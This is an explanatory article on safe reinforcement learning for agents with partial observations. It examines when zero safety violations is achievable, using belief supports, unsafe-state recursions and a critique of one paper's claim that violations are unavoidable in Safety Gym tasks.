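# Why zero safety violations can be infeasible for agents with partial observations in unknown environments

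## Agents that learn to act under a safety rule with a partial view

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts on its surroundings, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total future score. Robots have learned to walk this way, and drones to race. Outside a simulator, some of the agent's errors can injure people or wreck machines. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a safety rule that the agent must keep while it pursues its score, such as a minimum distance from other cars or a maximum dose in a treatment plan. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the best performance that satisfies the constraints "during training and deployment", and ranks a rule that must hold at every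 step as the strictest kind.

Zero violations is a natural requirement when even one collision is unacceptable. Whether an agent can meet it depends on how much its sensors reveal, how much it knows before it starts, and how accurate its learned model of the environment is. It also depends on what "zero" means, which researchers define in several ways.

### State, action and reward

At each time step, the environment is in some state, meaning everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number it tries to accumulate. One run from start to finish is an episode. For instance, in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train a humanoid robot in ten-second episodes with 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps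 per episode. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives an action or a set of probabilities over actions for each state. It learns by revising the policy based on the rewards that earlier versions received.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The effects of an action can be highly uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes this as having "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

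A reinforcement learner usually has to learn its environment's dynamics from experience, whereas an agent given the transition function in advance can plan with it. Here, an unknown environment is one whose dynamics and hazards the agent is not told beforehand.

### When the readings do not settle the state

Many different states can produce the same picture in a robot's camera. The partially observable Markov decision process covers this case. It keeps the four parts above and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation for each state the agent may have reached. An observation is partial if it does not determine the state.

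Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the robot recognises it on arrival. Squares 1, 2 and 4 look exactly alike. This is called aliasing, where different states give the same readings. The robot can try to move east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves the robot the opposite way. If the robot hits the wall at either end, it stays where it is.

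Suppose that the robot is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east and does not see the goal. From square 2 it would probably have reached the goal, so not seeing it is evidence against that start. The probabilities that the robot is now in squares 1 to 4 are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries east again and sees another blank square, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The two readings were identical, but the robot now has a much better idea of where it is because it remembers what it did.

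The history is the sequence of readings and actions so far, and the belief is the list of probabilities that follows from it. A policy that reacts only to the latest reading has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. With real cameras, the history soon becomes unwieldy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) note that the best policy is a function of all past images and actions, and that such a function is often infeasible to represent. Their agent therefore acts on a compact learned summary.

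For safety, it is often enough to track the belief support, which is the set of states that are still possible, without their probabilities. In the corridor, the support is {1, 2, 4} at the start and stays the same after both moves, because the motors might have failed each time. If the motors never failed, one move east without seeing the goal would leave {2, 4}, and a second would leave {4}, so the robot would know its position exactly. The unobserved state is whatever the whole history leaves open. With the unreliable motors, that is which of the three squares the robot occupies.

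To update the support, the agent lists every state the chosen action could lead to from any state in it, then removes those that could not have produced the new reading. This requires knowing which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) also relies on the fact that if some policy avoids the forbidden states with probability one from a given belief, then some policy does so from every belief with the same support. This holds because a policy that must never fail has to work from every state that is still possible, even one with probability 0.0001.

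### How strong is "zero violations"?

Let someone spill oil on square 1 of the corridor, and let the safety rule forbid the robot to be there. A violation is a time step at which the agent is in a forbidden state, so three steps on the oil make three violations. Write N for the number of violations in an episode, E[N] for its average over many episodes, and P for probability. Claims about safety then come in these forms:

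| Claim | Condition | Violations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost within a budget | E[N] ≤ d, with d above zero | Some in every episode, if they are few enough |
| Zero average cost | E[N] = 0 | None |
| No violation at any step, with probability one | P(N = 0) = 1 | None |
| No violation, with probability at least 1 − δ | P(N = 0) ≥ 1 − δ | Any number, in at most a share δ of episodes |

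Research most often states the safety rule as a budget. The problem is usually modeled as a constrained Markov decision process, which gives the agent a cost signal as well as a reward and caps the expected total cost. The cost can be a plain count of violations or a graded value. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give every state a cost between 0 and 1 and forbid states whose cost exceeds a threshold. They object to budgets because low-cost steps can offset a high-cost one.

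For example, suppose an episode has ten steps and a threshold of 0.5 per step. The robot is safe for nine steps, at a cost of 0.1 each, and hits a wall in the tenth, at a cost of 1. The total cost is 9 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.9, well within the budget of 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the episode passes despite the crash. Measured as excess over the threshold, the nine safe steps contribute −0.4 each and the crash contributes +0.5, for a sum of −3.1. Xiong and colleagues count only the positive excesses, so the safe steps cannot offset the crash, and their measure for the same episode is 0.5. With costs of 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0, their measure equals N, the number of steps with a cost of 1.

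Episodes without violations can also offset episodes with many, because the budget applies to an average over episodes. Suppose one policy commits one violation in every episode, while a second commits none in 99 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the remaining one. Both average one violation per episode, so both meet a budget of d = 1, but the probability of an episode without violations is 0 under the first policy and 0.99 under the second.

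A budget of exactly zero is another matter, provided that costs are never negative. Let p be the probability that an episode contains any violation. Clean episodes contribute nothing to the average, and every other episode contributes at least 1, so

E[N] ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

If E[N] is zero, p must be zero. If p is zero, then N is zero with probability one, so its average is also zero. Requiring zero average cost is therefore the same as requiring no violations with probability one. This still holds under the common practice of discounting later costs, because a positive cost times a positive weight is still positive. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this equivalence to seek a policy that never visits an unsafe state, by driving the expected cost to zero with standard tools. The equivalence requires that costs are never negative. If a forbidden state cost 1 and a safe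 one −1, an agent that spent half an episode on the oil would have an average cost of zero.

The same inequality, p ≤ E[N], relates any violation budget to the probability of a violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove it in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by adding up the chances of a violation at each step. The inequality limits p only when the budget is below 1. A budget of 25, which Wagner and colleagues cite as typical of one widely used benchmark, therefore puts no limit on the chance that an episode contains a violation.

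However, a small enough limit on the average number of violations can enforce a limit on their probability. Mestres and colleagues assign a cost of −δ/T to each safe step and 1 − δ/T to each unsafe step, where T is the number of steps in an episode, and require the expected total cost to be at most zero. For δ = 0.01 and 500 steps, δ/T is 0.00002. An episode with N violations has a total cost of N − δ, so the requirement is equivalent to E[N] ≤ δ, and Markov's inequality gives P(N = 0) ≥ 1 − δ. An expected total of zero does not mean zero violations, since safe steps have negative costs. The converse does not hold. The policy with 100 violations in every hundredth episode satisfies P(N = 0) ≥ 0.99, but it averages 1 violation per episode, a hundred times the limit set by the cost condition. Mestres and colleagues use the stricter condition in their experiments because training on the probability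 itself tended to stall, possibly because the signal is so sparse.

The guarantee with δ covers only one episode. If episodes are independent and each has a 0.99 probability of passing without a violation, the probability of 100 in a row without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### Violations while learning and violations afterwards

Each of these conditions applies to a single policy, but an agent's policy changes many times as it learns. A guarantee for the final policy doesn't cover the ones before it, and the early ones are the most likely to cause harm. An agent without prior knowledge of the hazards has to commit some violations before it can learn to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) make this point about methods that learn without a model of the environment.

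Wagner and colleagues aim for safety only in the finished policy. They assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, where a violation hurts nobody. For an idealised version of their method, they prove that the expected cost tends to zero in a finite environment that admits a zero-cost policy, but every policy before the limit may still have a positive cost. Carr and colleagues instead require every policy in the training sequence to avoid the forbidden states with probability one. They can require this because they give the agent a list of the possible transitions in advance.

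Wachi and colleagues sorted several dozen published algorithms by this distinction. Most methods built on an expected total cost guarantee safety only after convergence or not at all, though there are exceptions. Methods built on a constraint at every step typically guarantee safety during training too. Algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recorded data cannot commit violations while learning, because they do not act during that time.

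The experiments of Mestres and colleagues fall between the two standards. A humanoid learns, among other things, to squat without letting its base drop below 0.4 metres, and a small drone learns to avoid obstacles. Both policies act on observations rather than the full state. A theorem limits how far each successive policy can violate the constraint, with a confidence that declines in proportion to the number of updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not meet some of its assumptions. They plot the share of training episodes with at least one violation, and their method keeps that share well below that of an ordinary learner. Training ran in simulation, so none of these violations damaged a robot. On hardware, the drone avoided its obstacles.

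### States that are lost before anything has gone wrong

To avoid forbidden states, an agent must also stay out of situations where it can no longer be sure of avoiding them. A car heading towards a pedestrian one metre away at motorway speed has broken no rule yet, but the driver can't prevent a collision. Thomas and colleagues call such a situation "irrecoverable" and conclude that the car must plan at least as far ahead as the time it needs to stop. Xiong and colleagues give a more general definition of potentially unsafe states, as states that look safe but carry some chance of ending in a forbidden state whatever the agent does.

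In a toy example, a car drives along a road divided into cells toward a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance to the obstacle, in cells, and its speed, in cells per step. At each step the car lowers its speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, and then moves forward by the new speed. The safety rule forbids a distance of zero or less.

Working backwards from the collision identifies the potentially unsafe states. At distance 1 and speed 2, braking reduces the speed to 1, but the car still rolls one cell, into the obstacle. Keeping the speed or accelerating also causes a collision. Every action leads to a forbidden state, so this state is potentially unsafe. Distance 3 and speed 3 is also potentially unsafe, two steps before impact, because braking leads to distance 1 and speed 2, and the other actions lead straight to a collision. At distance 4 and speed 3, the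 car can avoid a collision only by braking at once. Continued braking takes it to distance 2 and speed 2, then to distance 1 and speed 1, and then to a standstill one cell short of the obstacle. In general, a car at speed v needs more than v(v − 1)/2 cells to stop before the obstacle.

Xiong and colleagues write this procedure as a recursion. Let Δ(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s. Let U₀ be the set of forbidden states, and let Uₖ contain the forbidden and potentially unsafe states when k steps remain. (They number the steps from the start of the episode; if the dynamics do not change during the episode, counting down from the end gives the same sets.) Then

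Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ ∪ { s : for every action a, Δ(s, a) contains a member of Uₖ }.

An action a is safe in state s, with k + 1 steps remaining, if Δ(s, a) contains no member of Uₖ. A policy with no violations therefore exists exactly when the starting state lies outside the set for the full length of the episode. If the start is inside that set, every action has a positive probability of leading to a state in the next set, and the same holds at each step down to U₀. The product of these probabilities is positive, so every policy has a positive probability of a violation. If the start is outside, the agent has at least one safe action, which leads only to states outside the next set, so it can keep choosing safe actions until the episode ends.

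This recursion depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so even a very rare failure can make many states potentially unsafe. Suppose that the car's brakes fail with probability one in a million at each step, leaving its speed unchanged. At distance 4 and speed 3, a failure would take the car to distance 1 at speed 3, where it can no longer avoid the obstacle. The original state, which was barely safe with reliable brakes, is therefore potentially unsafe. So is every other state in which the car is moving towards the obstacle with enough steps left to reach it, because the brakes could fail every time. A car that sets off with that much time remaining cannot achieve zero violations with probability one. However, the chance of a brake failure over 500 steps is below 0.0005, so a policy that always leaves the car room to stop satisfies the condition with δ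 = 0.001.

The recursion takes two inputs, the forbidden states and the possible successors of every action. The agent must also know its present state to look up a safe action. In the problem that Xiong and colleagues study, the agent observes its state but lacks both inputs. Their algorithm starts with empty successor lists, so it initially treats every action as safe, and it fills in the lists from experience. Xiong and colleagues bound the total violation caused by starting this way. An agent with a partial view may not know its present state either. For the toy car with sound brakes, keeping speed 3 is safe seven cells from the obstacle but makes a collision unavoidable at six, and the agent may not be able to tell these distances apart from a blurred image.

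## The single-camera study and its claim that violations are unavoidable

In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations* (2023), presented at the Learning for Dynamics & Control Conference in July 2024, Zhan, Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach targets and avoid hazards using only the picture from a front-facing camera. The robots still broke the safety rule, though less often than robots trained with two competing methods, and Zhan and colleagues call these violations unavoidable in a two-sentence remark.

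The agent must follow the rule at every step without being told which states are forbidden. A detector κ returns 1 in a forbidden state and 0 elsewhere. Zhan and colleagues cap the sum of κ over an episode at a budget D and aim to push D towards zero while the agent is still learning.

### From pixels to a barrier

Each camera image has 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. The agent does not choose actions from these numbers directly. It uses a world model, a set of neural networks that compress images into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict how that list will change. Training repeats this cycle:

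1. The agent starts with a store of randomly generated episodes, each a sequence of images, actions, rewards and detector labels.
2. An encoder learns to compress each image into a latent state, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from it. A transition model learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Two more networks predict the reward and the detector's label. A single loss adds up the errors in the latent state, reward, label and rebuilt image.
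3. The world model generates imaginary trajectories, and the agent improves its policy on these. Violations in imagination harm nothing, so the agent needs fewer steps in the actual environment.
4. The agent runs the new policy in the environment, with some random noise added to its actions, and stores the result.

The safety rule enters at the third step, through an idea from control theory. A barrier function gives every state a number, positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones, and serves as a certificate that a system which starts safe will stay safe. Zhan and colleagues train a network B to play this role for latent states. Let z be the current latent state and z′ the expected next one under the policy. Besides having the right sign, B should satisfy

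B(z′) − B(z) + α(B(z′)) > 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(x) = x, for example, the condition becomes B(z′) > B(z)/2. From a state with value 0.8, the robot must expect to land above 0.4, so the value may shrink but cannot cross zero. From an unsafe state with value −0.8, it must expect to land above −0.4, which moves it back towards safety.

Zhan and colleagues call the function "barrier-like" because it does not certify anything. The condition applies to the expected next state, and the actual one may be worse. The policy is also only penalised for breaching the condition. It minimises a weighted sum of the breaches minus the expected reward, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh a breach. The learned safety predictor classifies latent states as safe or unsafe, and it can be wrong. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee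 with partial observations.

The detector can have better information than the policy, which has only one camera. Zhan and colleagues write that the detector "might be a fusion of different types of sensors". Suppose a robot backs into a hazard, and the detector returns 1 while the camera shows clear floor ahead. If the hazard appeared in an earlier image, the world model can learn to remember it, because its transition model is a recurrent network that carries information forward. If the hazard never came into view, the images and actions may be identical to those of a robot reversing harmlessly. The predictor can then at best learn how often such a move causes a violation, even if the detector's labels are accurate.

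### Six tasks and two measures of cost

The experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves around a flat arena, and the layout changes at random at the start of every 1,000-step episode. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter. Some tasks add vases, which it must not touch, or gremlins, which are blocks that move around. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the total cost of an episode equals N, its number of violations. Zhan and colleagues used the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with limited computing power:

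| Task | Robot | Job | What costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Point, which turns and drives | Reach a goal area | Hazards |
| PointGoal2 | Point | Reach a goal area | More hazards, and vases |
| PointButton1 | Point | Press the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons |
| PointPush1 | Point | Push a box to a goal area | Hazards |
| CarGoal1 | Car, with two driven wheels | Reach a goal area | Hazards |
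| DoggoGoal1 | Doggo, with four legs | Reach a goal area | Hazards |

Training lasted one million steps per task, or two million for DoggoGoal1. Zhan and colleagues measured safety in two ways. Cost return is the average number of violations per episode under the current policy. Cost regret is the number of violations in the whole of training divided by the number of training steps. (Ray and colleagues call it the cost rate.)

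For example, suppose a learner commits 60 violations in each of its first 200 episodes and 5 in each of the next 800. It commits 12,000 + 4,000 = 16,000 violations in a million steps, which gives a cost regret of 0.016. Its final cost return is 5. A learner that commits 16 violations in every episode has the same cost regret but a final cost return of 16. Zhan and colleagues divide each method's cost regret by that of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs.

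The main comparison is with two other methods that learn a world model from pixels: Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, and LAMBDA. LAMBDA samples several world models that fit the data and trains its policy on the worst cost and the best reward among their predictions. The new method had a lower cost return than both on all six tasks, meaning its final policies were safer. Its cost regret, which reflects safety over the whole training run, was also lower on every task except PointGoal2, the only one from the benchmark's harder level.

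Part of this advantage may come from a difference in aims. Hogewind and colleagues trained Safe SLAC to stay within the usual budget of 25 violations per episode. Their algorithm raises the weight on safety when an episode exceeds the budget and lowers it when an episode stays below, so training does not push a policy with 20 violations per episode toward fewer. The barrier penalty, by contrast, applies to every predicted violation.

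Zhan and colleagues also compared their method with three algorithms that learn without a world model, each trained for at least ten times as many steps. Their method ended with the lowest cost return on most tasks, and its rewards were usually similar or higher. The exception was PointPush1, where the algorithms without a world model earned more reward. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the yellow box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it. Hogewind and colleagues also saw low rewards on this task and gave the same explanation, noting that agents with other sensors earned much more. Still, the policy from Hogewind and colleagues stayed within its cost budget, and Zhan and colleagues report fewer violations for their method than for the other methods with world models. The blocked view therefore seems to have reduced reward more than safety on this task.

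### What Remark 3 claims

In Remark 3, Zhan and colleagues say the remaining violations are "unavoidable in our setup" because the agent gets only partial images from a single front-view camera, in an unknown environment and without state information. In the same sentence, they call zero violations "a hard problem to solve". This second claim is weaker, since a hard problem may still have a solution, and the paper proves neither claim. They add that the model may confuse safe and unsafe images because of learning errors.

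Written out as an argument, the remark has three stated premises and needs a fourth:

1. The camera image does not determine the state.
2. The environment is unknown.
3. The learned model makes errors.
4. (Unstated) At some point in the task, the agent has no action that is safe whatever the hidden facts are.

The first three can all be true of an agent that never commits a violation. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner in a dark house cannot see the stairs, has not been told where they are, and has a wrong map. It will not fall if it stays on its charging dock. It risks falling once it has to clean a floor where any direction might lead to the stairs.

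The fourth premise makes a violation unavoidable. If every available action is unsafe in some state that is still possible, then every action has a positive probability of leading to a violation, now or later. The first two premises explain why some facts are hidden from the agent, but they do not imply that the agent needs to act differently depending on those facts. When it does, as when two states look the same but require opposite moves, one can prove that no policy is safe.

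Learning errors are a separate cause of violations. Even if a safe action exists, an agent with a faulty model may not choose it. Not every error leads to a violation, though. Classifying clear floor as a hazard only causes a detour, but the robot may enter a hazard that its model classifies as clear floor.

### A robot that stands still

The fourth premise can be checked at the start of each task by asking what would happen to a robot that never moved. The Safety Gym source file that builds the arenas, *engine.py*, draws random positions at the start of each episode and rejects any layout in which two objects are too close together. It then computes the cost of the starting state and stops with an error if that cost is not zero.

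Under the default settings, the robot's centre starts at least 0.8 units from the centre of any hazard. Hazards have a radius of 0.3, so a stationary robot stays at least 0.5 units from the edge. Hazards, vases and buttons do not move on their own. Gremlins do, but each one travels in a circle of radius 0.3 whose centre is at least 0.9 units from the robot's starting position, so its centre stays at least 0.6 units from a stationary robot. By default, the program adds no noise to the robot's actions. Individual tasks can change these distances, but the program always checks that the starting cost is zero.

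The costs also require some contact. The *Button* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the benchmark's successor, lists only pressing a wrong button, touching a gremlin and entering a hazard as costs for the first constrained level of the button task. A motionless robot should therefore score zero violations on all six tasks, although Doggo has to keep its balance. The robot would not need to see or learn anything about the arena to stand still. This is an inference from the placement rules, not a measured score, but it makes the literal reading of "unavoidable" hard to support.

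Such a robot would also earn no reward, since the reward comes from progress towards the goal. The claim in Remark 3 has to be about agents that do the task, and it needs a reward level r such that every policy earning at least r has a positive probability of a violation. For r = 0 the claim is false on these tasks. For a high enough r it may well be true, because a robot that must reach the goal quickly cannot take long detours or stop to look around. Zhan and colleagues do not specify a level.

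Some trained agents do worse than a parked robot on both reward and cost. Wagner and colleagues trained a range of algorithms with a cost limit of zero on harder versions of these tasks. On the task of driving the Car robot to a goal, the algorithm C-TRPO ended with an average reward of −2.1 and an average cost of 8.5 per episode, and the well-known algorithm CPO ended with −0.89 and 13. If the placement rules work the same way there, a parked car would score zero on both. Wagner and colleagues' own method earned a positive reward, 2.1, but only 66% of its episodes were free of violations.

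These robots had lidar, which in Safety Gym covers all directions, so a front camera's narrow view cannot explain their violations. Wagner and colleagues suggest that rare cost signals and noise in the training updates are partly responsible. This is evidence that learning error, the third premise, is enough to cause violations on tasks of this type.

### Three senses of "infeasible"

Fixing a reward level still leaves open what the agent is allowed to know. "Zero violations is infeasible" can mean any of the following:

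- **Infeasible even with full knowledge.** Every policy that earns the required reward risks a violation, even if it sees the whole state and knows the dynamics.
- **Infeasible with these readings.** A policy that sees the state could do the task safely, but no policy that sees only the sensor readings can, even if its designer knows exactly how the environment works.
- **Infeasible to learn without erring first.** In each environment that the agent might face, some policy based on its readings is safe, but no learning procedure avoids violations in all of them while it finds out which one it is in.

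The last of these depends on whether the choice is made before or after the environment is known. A designer who knows the environment can pick a policy to suit it, but a learning procedure has to be fixed beforehand and must work in whatever environment it meets. If one arena has an invisible hazard to the left and another has one to the right, each has a safe policy, but a robot that must go left or right on its first move cannot be safe in both.

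In the simpler tasks, an agent with full knowledge could probably avoid all violations. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) describes a test in an arena modelled on Safety Gym, with a Point robot, a goal and a hazard placed at random between them. The test divided the states and actions into a fine grid and checked whether any action in each state would reduce a numerical measure of danger. Safe control existed for almost all sampled states. In other Safety Gym tasks, the learned policy finished with zero violations. Results from one hand-built arena may not hold for tasks with gremlins or four-legged robots, but they fit the impression that a fully informed agent could steer around the hazards.

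It is harder to judge whether the camera rules out a safe policy. The Point robot can turn on the spot to look in every direction before it drives off, and a policy with memory can use what it saw. This works for stationary hazards, but less well when a gremlin moves after the robot has turned away or when a box fills the picture. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly zero cost from images alone on the successor benchmark, using a planner inside a learned world model. However, its robots had a rear camera as well as a front one, so the result does not show that one camera is enough.

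*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the difference between learning and the finished policy most clearly. In its experiment with the Point robot, which used no model of the dynamics, policies committed a few violations early in training, but the final policy committed none. The paper states that it cannot guarantee training without violations, though it suggests that a good enough starting policy might make this possible. The early violations resulted from learning, since the same robot with the same sensors later avoided them.

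The reasons given in Remark 3 support different senses of "infeasible". The single camera suggests that zero violations is infeasible with these readings, while the unknown environment suggests that learning without making mistakes is infeasible. Learning errors alone support neither conclusion, because a model that confuses two images after a million steps might distinguish them after ten million.

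The experiments help somewhat to separate these causes. The cost return fell as the agent learned, even though the camera stayed the same, so the camera cannot have forced the violations that later policies avoided. Some of the early violations also came from the algorithm itself, which begins with random episodes and adds noise to the robot's actions. The violations that remained at the end of training could be due to the camera, errors in the model, or the weight that the policy gives to reward. Counting them cannot show which explanation is right, and one method's failures cannot show that every other policy would fail too.

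## Hidden states that demand different actions

One can turn the camera part of Remark 3 into a proof for tasks in which two states look the same but require opposite moves. The proof holds for any sensor and any learning algorithm, but it does not apply to the many agents with poor sensors that have an action that is safe in both states.

### Two states with one history

Suppose that everything a robot has observed and done so far is compatible with two states, A and B. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) define an observation-based strategy as one that chooses each action with the same probability after any two runs with the same observations. Any policy that depends only on observations and past actions meets this definition, however much it remembers, so it cannot treat A and B differently.

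Suppose also that no action is safe in both A and B. A deterministic policy picks one action for this history, and that action is unsafe in at least one of the two states.

A policy that randomises does not escape. Let x be the probability that it chooses an action that is safe in A, and y the probability that it chooses one that is safe in B. No action counts towards both, so x + y ≤ 1. Assume for now that an unsafe action always ends in a violation. The chance of a violation is then at least 1 − x in A and at least 1 − y in B, and

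(1 − x) + (1 − y) = 2 − (x + y) ≥ 1.

The policy's chances of a violation in the two states add up to at least 1, so its chance in the worse state is at least 50%.

Now suppose that, given the history, the state is A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Since 1 − y is at least x, the average chance of a violation satisfies

p(1 − x) + (1 − p)(1 − y) ≥ p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x ≥ min(p, 1 − p).

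The middle expression is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot fall below the smaller of the two. A policy does best on average by always choosing the action that suits the more probable state.

If an unsafe action leads to a violation only with some probability η or more, both bounds are multiplied by η. They remain above zero, which still rules out zero violations with probability one. The bounds apply only once the agent has reached this history, so they don't constrain an agent that can avoid it.

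More computing power does not help, because the proof assumes only that the policy depends on the history. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) calls such a limit fundamental, meaning that it holds whatever form the policy takes, however it was trained, and however much computation it uses. More data from earlier encounters does help up to a point. The agent can learn p and which action suits which state, and so reduce a poor policy's violation probability to min(p, 1 − p). Past data cannot reduce it further, because it does not reveal whether the current state is A or B. To tell them apart, the agent needs a current reading that differs between the two.

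### A blind junction

A delivery robot in a warehouse reaches a T-junction too fast to stop and has to turn left or right. Shelves hide both aisles from its camera, and a pallet blocks one of them just past the corner. The robot knows that the pallet is on the right in 90% of encounters and on the left in 10%.

| Policy | Chance of a crash, pallet on the right | Chance of a crash, pallet on the left | Average |
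|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Turn left nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Always turn right | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Always turning left gives the lowest average, which equals the bound, min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10. Matching the turns to the odds gives an average nearly twice as high. Flipping a fair coin is best only if the robot knows nothing about the odds and wants to limit its risk in the worse state.

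A robot that follows the best policy has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of crashing at least once in 20 independent encounters, and it crashes twice on average. These figures depend on the encounters being independent. If the pallet stayed in the same aisle all day, a robot with a memory would learn where it was from the first encounter.

### What a safe stop changes

If the robot instead arrives slowly enough to stop in front of the wall, stopping is safe wherever the pallet is. The proof then fails at the step x + y ≤ 1, because stopping counts towards both x and y. A robot that always stops has x = y = 1, so the bound on its violations is zero, even though its camera is no better than before.

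The bound applies again if the robot has to make progress. Suppose it must turn into one of the aisles, without a further look, in at least a share q of encounters. Its readings are the same wherever the pallet is, so the pallet's location doesn't change how often the robot turns into each aisle. Its average chance of a crash is therefore at least q × min(p, 1 − p), or 5% when q = 0.5.

A robot arm experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the same pattern. The arm tilted an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle was either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains was a violation. The camera showed spills after they happened, but could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. A safety filter stopped the motion if a learned model put the chance of a spill above a threshold.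 Kim and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would let through about 12% of spills, then ran 50 trials with the bottle empty and 50 with it full.

With the camera alone, the arm completed the pouring motion in 14% of trials with a full bottle and 18% with an empty one. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the argument predicts equal rates when both bottles look alike. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, the arm still poured from 14% of the full bottles, but from 60% of the empty ones. For the arm with only a camera, the safe stop was refusing to pour. It could have avoided every spill by never pouring, but it would also have refused every harmless request.

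Stopping is not always safe either. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) study robots among moving objects whose future behaviour is unknown. They treat each unseen point as an object that could move in any direction at top speed, so the area guaranteed to stay free shrinks with time. If the nearest unseen point is 10 metres away and nothing moves faster than 2 metres per second, the robot's present position is guaranteed to stay free for only 5 seconds. Eventually no position is guaranteed to be free, whether the robot moves or not, so Bouraine and colleagues conclude that collision avoidance cannot be guaranteed in general.

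Bouraine and colleagues settle for a weaker rule, that the robot must be at rest if a collision happens. To follow it, the robot must avoid any state in which it would hit something before it could brake to a halt, and they prove that their navigation method always does so. If every moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions. Whether a safe stop exists thus depends partly on how the safety rule defines a violation. A robot parked in a crowd may still break a rule that forbids all contact, but it can't break one that forbids contact only while the robot is moving.

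### From one decision to many

The robot had no safe choice at the junction because it had arrived too fast. A few metres earlier, it could still have braked. A multi-step analysis has to find the last point at which a safe choice exists. For an agent that sees everything, the recursion for potentially unsafe states does this. For an agent with a partial view, the same recursion works on belief supports instead of states.

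Suppose that the agent has belief support B and takes action a. Each reading it might then receive leaves it with a new support. Let L₀ contain every support that includes a forbidden state, and let Lₖ contain the supports from which the agent cannot rule out a violation within k steps. Then

Lₖ₊₁ = Lₖ ∪ { B : for every action a, some possible next support belongs to Lₖ }.

With k + 1 steps remaining, a common safe action is one that can lead only to next supports outside Lₖ. A policy with zero violations exists exactly when the starting support lies outside Lₖ for k equal to the episode length. The proof is the same as for states. Chatterjee and colleagues use the equivalent construction for runs of unlimited length.

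For the junction, the support always contains two states, "pallet left" and "pallet right". At the corner, turning left is unsafe in one state and turning right is unsafe in the other, so this support belongs to L₁. One step earlier, the robot can drive on or brake. Driving on leads to the corner with both states still possible, so the earlier support would belong to L₂ if the robot had no other choice. Braking leads to a standstill, which is safe in both states, so braking is the only common safe action.

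A robot that knew which side the pallet was on could safely drive on and turn toward the other side. But driving on is unsafe for a robot that does not know and will not find out in time. It is therefore not enough to check that an action would be safe in each possible state if the agent knew it was in that state. The check must also account for what the agent will know later.

Telling a learning agent its belief support is not enough to keep it safe. When Carr and colleagues tried this, their agents still made unsafe choices during training and sometimes afterwards, because the support summarizes the past but doesn't show where each action could lead. Their shields address this by blocking every action that could lead to a support from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

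### Memory and deliberate looking

A smaller belief support gives the agent more actions to choose from, since each action has to be safe in fewer states. Remembering past observations keeps the support small at no risk. If the robot passed the aisle a minute ago and saw the pallet, it only has to remember where the pallet was, provided nobody has moved it.

The agent can also act to learn. After braking, the warehouse robot can creep forward until its camera clears the shelves. If it sees the pallet on the right, the support shrinks to one state and turning left becomes safe. The robot then finishes its task without a violation, and the poor view has only delayed it. Adding a ceiling camera would prevent the delay too.

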